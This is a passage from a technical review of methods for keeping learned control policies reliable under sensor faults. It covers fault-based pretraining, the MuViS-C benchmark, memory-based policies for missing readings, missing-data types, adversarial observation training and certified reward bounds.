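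Brandt and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a 1963 Corvette racing on two tracks, one of which was absent from the training data. They compared it with the same network without pretraining and with a network pretrained only on readings replaced by their averages, the usual form of masking. The network pretrained on averages did best when a sensor was replaced by its average. But with a bias of one standard deviation on the unfamiliar track, it did worse than the network without pretraining. Sensor dropout has the same limitation. The network pretrained on all three faults was the most robust to bias, and it also handled a doubled signal, a scaling fault missing from its training. Further tests showed that much of this robustness came from pretraining on bias. The gains under noise were small.

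Another test of the method used a real car, a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself at racing speed on a skidpad. The learned network estimated the sideslip angle, and a conventional controller used the estimate to steer the car along a planned path. While the car was moving, software added heavy noise or a bias to one wheel-speed sensor, or replaced its reading with the average. With the network that had no pretraining, a safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. With the pretrained network, the car stayed on a stable path.

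The exception was the forward-speed sensor. When it failed, the car became unstable with the pretrained network too, although the other network's estimates, calculated in parallel, were even worse. The trial is unusual because errors in the estimate affected the car's movement and so the next readings. But it covered one car and few runs, the faults were artificial, and the controller was not learned.

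### Nine datasets and three defences

MuViS-C, a virtual-sensor benchmark that Brandt and colleagues published in 2026, compares this pretraining with other defences. It has nine datasets: two on air pollution, three on a racing car's sideways velocity, and one each on heart rate, battery charge, tyre temperature and a chemical concentration in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. There are ten fault types: bias, noise, two forms of scaling, two of drift, two of saturation, spikes, and a stuck value. Each test corrupts only one channel, at 20 levels of severity, up to 3 standard deviations for a bias.

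The models are two kinds of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and four neural networks: a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a network that mixes information with simple layers. Brandt and colleagues then gave the transformer three defences, one at a time: sensor dropout, the fault-based pretraining, and adversarial training, which adds the small errors that damage the estimate most.

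The first and last columns of the table compare each model with the best one on each dataset, so a value of 1 would mean the model was best on every dataset. The middle column divides a model's error under faults by its error on clean data. All values are geometric means over the nine datasets.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults ÷ clean error | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.449 | 1.281 | 1.202 |
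| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.297 | 1.385 | 1.162 |
| Convolutional network | 1.027 | 2.112 | 1.403 |
| Recurrent network | 1.222 | 1.529 | 1.209 |
| Mixing network | 1.889 | 1.395 | 1.705 |
| Transformer | 1.329 | 1.716 | 1.476 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.687 | 1.482 | 1.618 |
| Transformer, fault-based pretraining | 1.601 | 1.272 | 1.318 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.430 |

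Every defence lowered the transformer's relative error (its error under faults divided by its clean error), from 1.716 to 1.253 in the best case. But every defence also raised the clean error, by 20% with pretraining, 27% with dropout and 33% with adversarial training. Only pretraining clearly reduced the absolute error under faults, which was 11% lower than the undefended transformer's. Adversarial training reduced it by 3%. Ranking models by relative error alone would favour those that start out inaccurate, as the mixing network shows.

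The pretrained model's lower accuracy on clean data contradicts the earlier racing results, where pretraining improved accuracy on the familiar track and made no difference on the other. In the benchmark, its error on clean data from a racing dataset in the same collection was 32% higher than the plain transformer's. This may be because the benchmark tuned the plain transformer for each dataset in 100 trials but took most of the pretraining settings from the earlier paper.

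The benchmark used a severe version of dropout that chose the surviving sensors uniformly from all possible combinations, so it removed half the sensors on average. With the 22 sensors of the racing datasets, the network would receive a complete set about once in four million windows, or a few times during training. This could explain part of dropout's clean loss, and a lower removal rate might reduce it. With a perfect fault detector, dropout still scored 1.034, far better than pretraining (1.208) and adversarial training (1.275), and it ranked first on every dataset.

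Boosted trees did well without any training on faults. CatBoost had the lowest absolute error under faults, and XGBoost had the best average rank. This is probably because a decision tree only compares readings with thresholds, so a wildly wrong value has no more effect than one just past the last threshold. Trees are harder to use as policies, because most deep reinforcement learning algorithms need to adjust weights gradually, but they could supply an estimate to a policy instead.

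On the chemical-plant data, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their clean error under faults, but this is weak evidence that they tolerate faults. Even on clean data, XGBoost's error was only about 24% lower than that of always guessing the average concentration, and a model that gets so little information from its sensors has little to lose when one fails. Under faults, the pretrained transformer did worse than this constant guess on both the chemical-plant and heart-rate data. Every model did no better than the constant guess for at least one combination of fault and channel on some dataset.

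The two strongest defences had also been trained or tuned on some of the test faults. Pretraining included bias and noise, and Brandt and colleagues tuned the strength of the adversarial training on bias, noise and sensors stuck at their average. The benchmark also has no control loop, unlike the trial with the Lexus.

### Steam generators, boilers and tanks

Process control has fewer examples, and they come from simulators. In *Fault-tolerant control system for once-through steam generator based on reinforcement learning algorithm*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a 3 MW steam generator, the part of a nuclear plant where the reactor's heat turns water into steam. The policy receives the steam pressure, its deviation from the set point, and the deviation one step earlier. It can leave the feedwater flow unchanged or raise or lower it by 0.001 or 0.0001. The reward is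 1 when the deviation is below 0.01 and otherwise falls in proportion to the deviation.

The small adjustments add up, so the controller can keep correcting until it finds a flow that suits the current fault. Li and colleagues report that the pressure settled near the set point despite sensor faults, and that their controller worked better than a learned controller with a fixed strategy. However, all three inputs come from the pressure sensor, whose readings cannot reveal a constant bias. The simulator provides the true pressure, but a real plant would need a second pressure instrument or some other estimate for the controller to detect that its correction was working.

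Wardell (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control*, used a much wider range of faults in simulations of a steam boiler and a system of four connected tanks. He listed the possible effects of faults and cyber-attacks on sensors and actuators, generated data from runs with these effects, and trained recurrent networks on the data to choose control actions without a separate fault detector. He aimed to show that a fixed controller does not need to know in advance which fault will occur, provided its training covers enough faults.

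On the four tanks, Wardell compared the networks with a controller that first identifies the fault and then adapts. The networks kept or regained control better, and they did not have to wait for a diagnosis. The difference was largest in tests that imitated Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. But he used the same list of effects for training and testing, so the comparison gives little evidence about faults not on the list.

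## Policies with memory for missing and intermittent readings

Most of the policies covered so far act on one set of readings at a time, so when a sensor stops reporting, they can use only the other sensors. A policy with memory can also use that sensor's earlier readings and the actions the controller has taken since.

### The belief over states

Missing readings make a plant a POMDP just as noise does, even if every sensor is exact when it works. The controller can handle this with a *belief state*, which Bloor and colleagues define as a probability distribution over the possible true states that summarises all past observations and actions. The controller can use the belief in place of the full history, which gets longer at every step.

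The controller updates its belief in two stages. It uses a model of the plant to predict how the last action changed the state, and when a reading arrives it raises the probability of the states that fit the reading. During a gap it can only predict. For the tank the belief is a bell curve, with a mean m and a variance P. At each step without a reading they change as follows:

m becomes 0.9m + u
P becomes 0.81P + 0.76

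Just after a reading from sensor 1, P is about 0.04. It rises to 0.79 one step later, to 2.6 after five steps, and eventually to 4, the variance of a tank that nobody measures or controls. The Kalman filter does this calculation for any linear model.

A neural policy seldom computes a belief explicitly. It learns a substitute, and the common architectures do this in different ways:

- A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old hidden state to replace. With a missingness flag among its inputs, the network can learn to close the gate when a reading is blank.
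- A state-space model multiplies each stored number by a learned factor at every step and adds the new input. Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, started these factors between 0.9 and 0.999 in one such model. Half of a stored value fades in about 7 steps at the lower end and in about 700 at the upper end.
- A transformer keeps a window of recent readings and calculates how much weight to give each one. It can skip the blanks, but it loses everything older than the window. With a window of 16 steps and one reading a minute, a probe that has been out for half an hour leaves only blanks.
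- A learned world model is a network trained to predict the plant's behaviour. It keeps a recurrent state, predicts the next one, and corrects the prediction when an observation arrives, much as in the two stages above.

*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested a world model of this kind on simulated cooperating agents. When zeros replaced one agent's audio signal in half of the steps, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. The success rate of a second world model, which joined all the inputs into one long list, fell to 30.9%. This model also had memory, but it treated the zeros as ordinary data, so they corrupted its internal state and the policy could not recover.

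### Three ways to handle a gap

The tank described so far doesn't need memory to handle missing readings. The policy cancels the whole deviation in one step, so when readings are missing, the best guess for the temperature is always the set point. Memory becomes useful if the heating and cooling are weaker. Suppose they can change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, and both thermometers stop reporting just after a reading of 4 degrees. The table shows the average temperature that follows. Random disturbances add the same scatter in all three cases.

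| Steps after the last reading | Hold the last value | Fill with the average (zero) | Track the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| 5 | −1.73 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 10 | −5.12 | 1.01 | 0 |

Holding the last value works for three steps because the tank is still too warm. After that, the held value acts like a stuck sensor, and the controller keeps cooling a tank that is already cold. Holding the last value is safe only when the gap is short compared with the plant's response time.

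Filling in missing readings with the average makes the controller stop cooling after the first step. The tank then drifts back to the set point by itself, which is slow but harmless here. If the plant did not settle by itself, this method would leave it uncontrolled. A network that predicts the missing value from recent history should do better at first, but its errors can compound, as they did for Peri and colleagues on the simulated Cassie robot.

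The belief gives the best result as long as the model behind it is right. If colder liquid starts flowing in during the gap and lowers the temperature by 0.3 degrees at every step, the belief stays at zero while the tank's temperature falls towards 3 degrees below the set point. A learned memory has the same weakness, and it may also behave unpredictably in a gap longer than any in its training.

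A policy can also remember a plan. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a transformer proposes actions for nearly the whole task at the start, then revises the remaining actions as new observations come in. If observations stop, the robot can continue with the plan. Zhuang and colleagues report a 60% higher average success rate in simulated tests with moving objects or missing observations. During a gap, the robot follows the plan open-loop, so it cannot correct for disturbances until observations return.

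A late reading also leaves a gap until it arrives. Zhan et al. (2026), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, trained the belief and the policy together to handle such delays and found in simulation that this was essential.

### Why the reading is missing

Statisticians divide missing data into three types by what causes the gap, and the type determines whether a missing reading is itself evidence about the plant. Suppose a concentration is high 10% of the time and normal otherwise, and the controller has no other information.

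Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance of a gap does not depend on the state, as when a radio link randomly loses one packet in five. If the concentration is high 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is high after a blank as (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2). This is still 10%, because the loss rate cancels out.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on things the controller can observe. Gaps from scheduled probe cleaning are an example, because the controller can read the clock. The reading is blank at cleaning time whether the concentration is high or normal, so the probability again stays at 10%. If staff cleaned the probe early because they saw foam that no instrument records, the blank would carry information and the data would no longer be MAR.

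Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on something unobserved, such as the missing value itself. Suppose a concentration is high 10% of the time, and the analyser measuring it fails 90% of the time when it is high and 5% of the time otherwise. After one missing reading, the probability that the concentration is high rises to 67%. If the concentration doesn't change and failures are otherwise independent, a second missing reading raises it to 97%. A controller that fills the gap with the average or the last normal value would treat a dangerously high concentration as normal.

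Sensor dropout removes readings regardless of the state, so it produces data that are missing completely at random (MCAR). A policy trained this way learns that a missing reading carries no information about the state. To prepare the policy for an analyser that fails more often at high concentration, the designer would have to make the simulated sensor fail in the same way.

Missing readings in fusion experiments are a real example close to MNAR. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* uses 11,573 discharges from the MAST tokamak and notes that signal dropouts cluster just before a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. When the benchmark corrupted the last steps of each input window, the prediction error of a recurrent network more than tripled, while that of a model using statistical features rose much less. The models made predictions but did not control the plasma.

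### Missingness-MDPs

*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) builds the three types into a POMDP. The state has a finite number of features, such as temperature and heart rate, each with a finite number of values. A *missingness function* gives the probability of every pattern of gaps in every state. Visible features are exact, so the model leaves out noise and silent faults. The designer knows how actions change the state but has to learn the missingness function from recorded observations and actions. In a general POMDP, such records are not enough to identify how observations depend on the state.

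Here, missing at random (MAR) means that all states that could have produced a given observation have the same probability of producing it. That probability therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, so the controller can update its belief without knowing it. Choosing the best policy still requires the missingness function. For instance, a controller that can expect a gap at noon might avoid starting a risky change at 11:55.

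Wendland and colleagues learn the missingness function by counting, and the method depends on the type:

| Cause of the gaps | Belief update needs the missingness function | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | No | Count how often each pattern of gaps occurs |
| MAR, depending only on features that are never missing | No | Count separately for each combination of those features |
| MNAR, with independent gaps and no feature affecting its own gaps | Yes | Count each feature's gaps separately for each combination of the others |
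| MNAR, with a feature affecting its own gaps | Yes | Not learnable in general |

The learnable MNAR case also requires every feature to be visible at least some of the time in every state. The analyser belongs in the last row because the records never show the concentration when the analyser fails. Laboratory samples taken during those failures could supply the missing concentrations.

For the learnable cases, they prove that, given enough data, the estimates come within any chosen error of the true probabilities, with any chosen confidence below 100%. By the inequality they use, estimating a single probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 relevant samples. They also prove that a policy computed from the estimates can be made arbitrarily close to optimal. This requires data in which every reachable state can occur, and a known lower limit on the smallest missingness probability.

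One step in Wendland and colleagues' proof needs repair. To cover all combinations of states and gap patterns at once, they divide the probability of being right among the combinations, but the rule they cite requires dividing the probability of being wrong. The argument works with that change. They acknowledge that the guarantee needs a very large number of samples in practice.

The method was tested on two small simulations: a doctor treating an infection, modeled with 800 states, and a predator chasing a partly hidden prey. With the right assumption about the gaps, the policies approached the performance of one computed from the true missingness function. For gaps missing completely at random (MCAR) in the chase, 100 observations were enough to learn that function. The algorithm for independent gaps did badly in the chase because the prey's two coordinates always disappear together. On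 the medical task, the same algorithm came close to the optimum even when the severity of the infection affected whether its own reading was missing, a case where the algorithm has no theoretical guarantee.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse on both tasks, with or without memory. The comparison favours the new method because it was given an exact model of how actions change the state, while PPO had to learn this by trial and error. PPO's memory was also basic, consisting only of recent observations and actions joined into one input. Few process plants have a small, finite model that is known exactly, so the definitions will probably transfer to them better than the algorithms.

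### Tests with random outages

In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) tested memory on simulated robot arms. They trained a memory network on expert demonstrations from several tasks, then fine-tuned it and the policy on each new task by reinforcement learning. At each step, all 39 input numbers became zero with a fixed probability, independently of earlier steps. The gaps are therefore missing completely at random (MCAR), and they last two steps on average when readings are available 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

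| Task | Policy | All readings | 80% available | 50% available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space memory | 95 | 45 | 9 |
| Slide a plate | Recurrent memory (LSTM) | 51 | 27 | 5 |
| Slide a plate | No memory | 46 | 24 | 1 |
| Press a handle | State-space memory | 82 | 62 | 7 |
| Press a handle | Recurrent memory (LSTM) | 48 | 28 | 3 |
| Press a handle | No memory | 39 | 20 | 1 |
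| Close a drawer | State-space memory | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Close a drawer | Recurrent memory (LSTM) | 72 | 72 | 66 |
| Close a drawer | No memory | 64 | 55 | 37 |

Noronha and Liang claim that the method keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half of the observations are missing. Their results support this only on the drawer task. On the other two tasks, the state-space version lost about nine tenths of its success rate. Much of its lead over the memoryless policy was already present when no readings were missing. On the plate task with 80% availability, it kept 47% of its original success rate, while the memoryless policy kept 51%.

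The paper attributes the drawer result to feedback from the arm's own joints between camera observations, but the joint readings were among the 39 numbers that went blank. A more likely reason is that an arm already pushing a drawer can finish by continuing to push.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues (ICLR 2026, main conference) used a more elaborate failure process on four simulated walking and running robots. The "sensor drift" in their subtitle means a change in the pattern of observations, not a sensor gradually losing accuracy. Failed sensors read zero and a flag marks them, so these are announced faults.

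At each step, each sensor has a 1% chance of failing, and each of three groups of sensors has a 55% chance of failing together. A failed sensor or group has a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so a sensor works about 61% of the time. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call the failures persistent, but with these settings an outage lasts only about 1.1 steps on average, compared with 1.6 if losses at the same overall rate were independent from step to step. The policies therefore had to handle only very short gaps, unlike those that a dead probe leaves in a plant.

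Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained PPO with a memoryless network, several recurrent and state-space networks, and several transformers, using eight random seeds for each. With all readings present, the memoryless network often scored highest, because one observation already reveals nearly everything about these robots. Under failures, a plain transformer had the highest median scores. The recurrent and state-space networks were often little better than the memoryless one, and a transformer that processes each variable separately did badly throughout. The researchers attribute the plain transformer's lead to its ability to attend directly to whichever past readings are present, whereas a recurrent network has to pass the information through its hidden state at every step.

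They also derive a limit on the reward lost to failures:

average loss ≤ L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ) × sum over sensors of (1 − π_i) × h_i

Here 1 − π_i is the fraction of time that sensor i is down, and h_i is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to a change in its input, and L_Q measures how strongly the future reward responds to a change in action. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the experiments, sets the weight given to later rewards. Halving the downtime or L_π halves the bound.

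A second term allows for bad luck and grows with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the robot and its sensors no longer depend on how they started. With γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, this term reaches its maximum at a mixing time of about 9 steps. Beyond that, the bound is no tighter than assuming the largest possible loss at every step, so it would be of little use for a plant with outages of several hours.

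The bound also assumes that failures are independent of the state, so it does not cover the analyser that fails at high concentration. It applies to a policy that acts only on the current observation, so it does not explain why memory helped in the experiments.

Sound tests of policies with memory on missing readings seem to be scarce in process, building and medical control. The closest medical example, *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), compared policies for choosing drug doses from incomplete and noisy observations. Recurrent policies did slightly better than memoryless ones when they could observe the full state, and much better when they could not. The memoryless policies often lost their gains later in training. The study supports using memory when some quantities are never measured, but it did not test sensors that drop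 out and return.

### Faults that outlast the memory

Memory helps less when a sensor changes permanently. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested groups of recurrent policies on a simulated running robot and shifted one reading, as a hard impact on a joint might. None of the policies could move until they were allowed to keep learning. Those trained with 50% or 70% of the inputs visible then regained nearly all of their original performance. When a sensor was lost completely, the 50% version recovered only partly.

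A belief also depends on a correct description of the sensors. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the sensors can deviate from their assumed behaviour, for example through calibration drift, before a policy's expected reward falls below a chosen threshold. The calculation needs an explicit POMDP, which a designer who trains a neural policy in a simulator may not have.

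A world model can also help find faulty sensors. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) used the model's surprise, roughly how badly the observations fit its predictions, to choose which sensors to shut off. In driving simulators with up to five failed sensors, the agent kept high rewards by relying on the sensors that still gave useful signals. Shutting off a faulty sensor turns an unreported fault into a known missing reading, provided that enough healthy sensors remain for the model to detect the mismatch.

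## Training against worst-case errors in the readings

Sensor dropout and fault injection choose errors at random, so a rare but very harmful error may hardly appear in training. Worst-case training instead uses an algorithm called the *adversary* to search for the error that lowers the policy's reward most, within a limit set by the designer, and trains the policy on the corrupted readings. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels can cause a wrong answer.

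### The state-adversarial decision process

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formulated the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, and later work adopted this formulation. At each step the plant is in a true state s. An adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), and the policy chooses its action based on ŝ. The plant's next state depends on that action and on s, because a false reading does not change the plant itself. In the paper's experiments, B(s) contained every ŝ whose readings were all within ε, the *perturbation budget*, of their true values. For simulated walking robots the budgets were roughly 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations of each reading.

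For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the strongest adversary. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees ŝ, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the plant moves from s to s′, R is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The false state appears only in the policy term. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state, starting from any guess, converges to V because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Finding the worst case for a given policy is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's action is the false reading and its reward is −R.

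Suppose the adversary can shift the reading from the tank's sensor 1 by up to 0.2 degrees. Under u = −0.9y1, the error moves the next temperature by 0.9 times the size of the error, whatever the current temperature. The strongest attack shifts the reading by the full 0.2 degrees at every step, which raises the mean squared deviation only from 0.79 to 0.82.

Finding the best policy is much harder, and one may not even exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions. In state 1, action 1 earns nothing and stays, while action 2 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns 1 and stays, while action 2 earns nothing and leads from state 2 to state 3, or from state 3 to state 1. (Their list of transitions conflicts with their rewards, but this version fits the values they report.) The adversary can show any state as any other,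 and γ is 0.99.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Each action half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row earns 100 from every state when the readings are true, but always takes the wrong action when they are false. The other three policies ignore the readings, so false ones can't affect them.

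An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To get a value of 100 from states 2 and 3, it would always have to take action 1 there. To get a value above 0 from state 1, it would sometimes have to take action 2 there. But the adversary could show state 1 while the plant is in state 2 or 3, and the policy would then sometimes take action 2 and lose reward. No policy that uses only the current reading can meet both requirements. One solution is to fix the plant's starting state and maximise the value from that state alone. Another is to give the policy memory.

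### The smoothness penalty

Zhang and colleagues did not search for an optimal policy. They limited how much damage a false reading can do. Their argument treats the policy under attack as a second policy, which in state s takes the actions that π would take in ŝ. A known theorem limits the difference in value between two policies by the largest difference between their action probabilities. Applied to this pair, it gives

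largest loss of value ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if D is less than about 0.01. The bound is mainly useful for identifying what training should reduce.

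Total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an upper limit based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Suppose the policy draws one action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and fixed variance σ². The KL divergence is then (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²), and the penalty adds up its worst case over the states visited in training:

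penalty = ½ × sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/σ²

Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the usual loss. The penalty is large where a small error in the reading would change the action a lot. A plain gradient search for the worst corrupted reading ŝ would stall if it started at the true reading s, because the gradient is zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added noise to the gradient search or calculated an upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

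For a tank controller u = −ky1, the worst change in the action is kε, so the penalty favours a low gain k. Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by 69% but does little against the standard 2-degree bias. The tank still settles 1.67 degrees too cold, compared with 1.80, because a weaker controller reacts less to the false reading but also corrects real deviations more slowly. The mean squared deviation falls from 4.03 to 3.69 under the bias but rises from 0.79 to 0.92 in normal operation.

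The penalty worked much better on simulated robots. On a humanoid, a PPO policy without it scored 5,271 in normal operation and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, the policy scored 6,624 and 6,074. Training on attacked readings alone failed. On a one-legged hopping robot, a policy attacked in half of its training steps scored 174 even in normal operation, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

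### Training against a learned adversary

A policy's score under attack depends on the strength of the attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a stronger attack by training a neural network as the adversary, with the reward reversed. It needs no access to the policy's weights. On a simulated two-legged running robot with an error budget of 0.15, ordinary PPO scored 7,117 without errors and 5,486 with random errors. The learned adversary made the robot run backwards, which lowered the score to −660, so a test with random noise can miss a severe weakness.

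They then trained the policy and the adversary in turns, freezing the policy while the adversary improved, then the adversary while the policy improved. When the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a POMDP, so memory can help. In a small grid world, the adversary could shift the observed position by one cell, which was enough to make the best memoryless policy hit a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states almost removed the adversary's effect.

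For the robots, they used a recurrent network (LSTM) and also tried adding the smoothness penalty. The table gives each policy's score without errors, then its lowest score under six kinds of attack. For each method, they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty only | Learned adversary, LSTM | Learned adversary, LSTM and penalty |
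|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination had the best worst-case score on all four robots. Memory alone did not help, as an LSTM trained without an adversary scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. The penalty alone nearly halved the normal score on HalfCheetah. The combination lowered the normal score by 13% on HalfCheetah, 14% on Walker2d and 6% on Ant, and raised it by 4% on Hopper.

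These scores are several years old, and later work has extended the methods. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) applies worst-case training to off-policy algorithms, which can learn from stored experience. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) disturb the true state of the environment instead of the reading. They found that existing robust methods may not suit that problem, so a policy that tolerates false readings may not tolerate a changed plant. Their method first tunes the policy by supervised learning to avoid catastrophic failure, then trains it against an adversary.

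### Certified lower limits on reward

Even a strong attack may miss the worst error. A *certificate* is a calculated limit on the effect of any permitted error. One approach certifies each action separately. With the smoothness penalty, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that no permitted error would change any action in the video game Pong, for a budget of 1/255 of the pixel range. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, they could guarantee this for only 47.5% of actions. *CROP* (2021) calculates a radius for each step within which an error can't change the action. But if even one action can change, certificates for single steps no longer guarantee the total reward.

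Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it, both in training and in use. The noise hides small errors, because the distribution of what the policy receives hardly changes when an adversary shifts a reading by much less than σ. Suppose the total reward exceeds some threshold with probability at least p when there are no errors. Then under any permitted attack that probability is at least

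Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B is the square root of the sum of all squared errors over the whole run. The proof shows that the adversary can do no worse than spend its entire budget on one reading in the first step. This reduces a complicated sequence of errors to a single shifted bell curve, and it holds for any policy and any plant.

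In tests on four simple games and control tasks, the guaranteed scores for Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart were higher than the scores undefended policies achieved under an actual attack. The Pong game ended after one point, or roughly 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees did not scale to full games.

The same problem arises with lasting sensor faults, because B grows with their duration. With p = 0.99 and noise of σ = 1 degree, a 2-degree error in one step gives B = 2 and a guaranteed probability of 63%. If the error lasts two steps, the guarantee falls to 31%. If it lasts 100 steps, B is 20 and the guarantee is practically zero. Restoring it to 63% would take noise of σ = 10 degrees, five times the natural variation of the uncontrolled tank. Even 1 degree of noise raises the mean squared deviation in normal operation from 0.79 to 1.60 for a controller that reads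 only sensor 1, or to 1.21 if the designer lowers the gain to 0.5.

Newer certificates guarantee a different quantity. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a lower limit on the average reward by solving an optimisation problem. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extend this method to a risk-averse score, approximately the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander, a pole balanced on a cart, and a machine replacement problem. Policies trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had higher certified limits than risk-neutral ones, especially with large error budgets. With more risk aversion the limits fell again, because the policies became too cautious. The calculation assumes that the error occurs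 only at the first step, whereas a drifting instrument's error continues over time.

### Removing the sensor that matters most

*Admissable*, the September 2026 paper that earlier supplied a reason not to remove all sensors equally often, uses an adversary closer to a broken instrument. It can remove up to k readings, and the same readings stay missing for the whole episode. Stahlhofen and colleagues write the objective as

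max over π of min over u in U of v(s₀)

where u is a set of missing readings, U contains all the sets the adversary can choose, and v(s₀) is the value from the starting state when the readings in u are missing. The policy should do as well as possible when the adversary removes the most damaging set. Because the objective fixes the starting state, it avoids the conflict between states in the three-state example.

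Their experiments covered only k = 1. Training begins by removing each reading equally often. Every 5,000 steps, the algorithm runs test episodes with each reading missing in turn and records the average return aᵤ. It then sets the probability of removing reading u in proportion to

1/(aᵤ − l + 0.00000001)

where l is a lower limit on the returns, here 0, and the tiny added number prevents division by zero. For example, if the returns with three different readings missing are 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, their probabilities become 20%, 20% and 60%. Always removing the worst reading would match the objective more closely, but Stahlhofen and colleagues avoided this because it risks unstable training and forgetting how to handle the other losses.

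They tested the method with Soft Actor-Critic on simulated Hopper, Walker and Ant robots, which have 11, 17 and 105 readings, and measured the return under the most damaging loss of a single reading. Over five training runs, their method did better than uniform removal on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of readings. On Ant, uniform removal had exposed the policy to the loss of each reading, but the policy's return still collapsed when one particular reading was missing. An average over all possible losses could hide this weakness.

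The failure may come from too little practice. Uniform removal takes away each of Ant's readings in fewer than 1% of episodes. If losing one reading cuts the return to a tenth of what it is after losing any other, the sampling rule removes that reading in about 9% of episodes. A flag marks the missing reading, so an ideal learner would not need the extra practice, but a network with limited training apparently does.

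All these losses are announced faults, so the result does not cover sensors that give wrong readings. Stahlhofen and colleagues report only the score with the worst reading missing, not how much their method lowers the score in normal operation. Testing every possible loss also takes more computation as more readings go missing. With two missing readings on Ant, there would be 5,460 pairs to test.

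### How well the budgets match instrument faults

For the uncontrolled tank, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 degrees, a tenth of the standard 2-degree bias. The policy u = −0.9y1 easily tolerates the smaller error but not the larger one. Worst-case training at such a budget can still help a neural network, whose output may jump when a reading changes slightly, but passing a test with errors this small is weak evidence that a controller tolerates a failed instrument.

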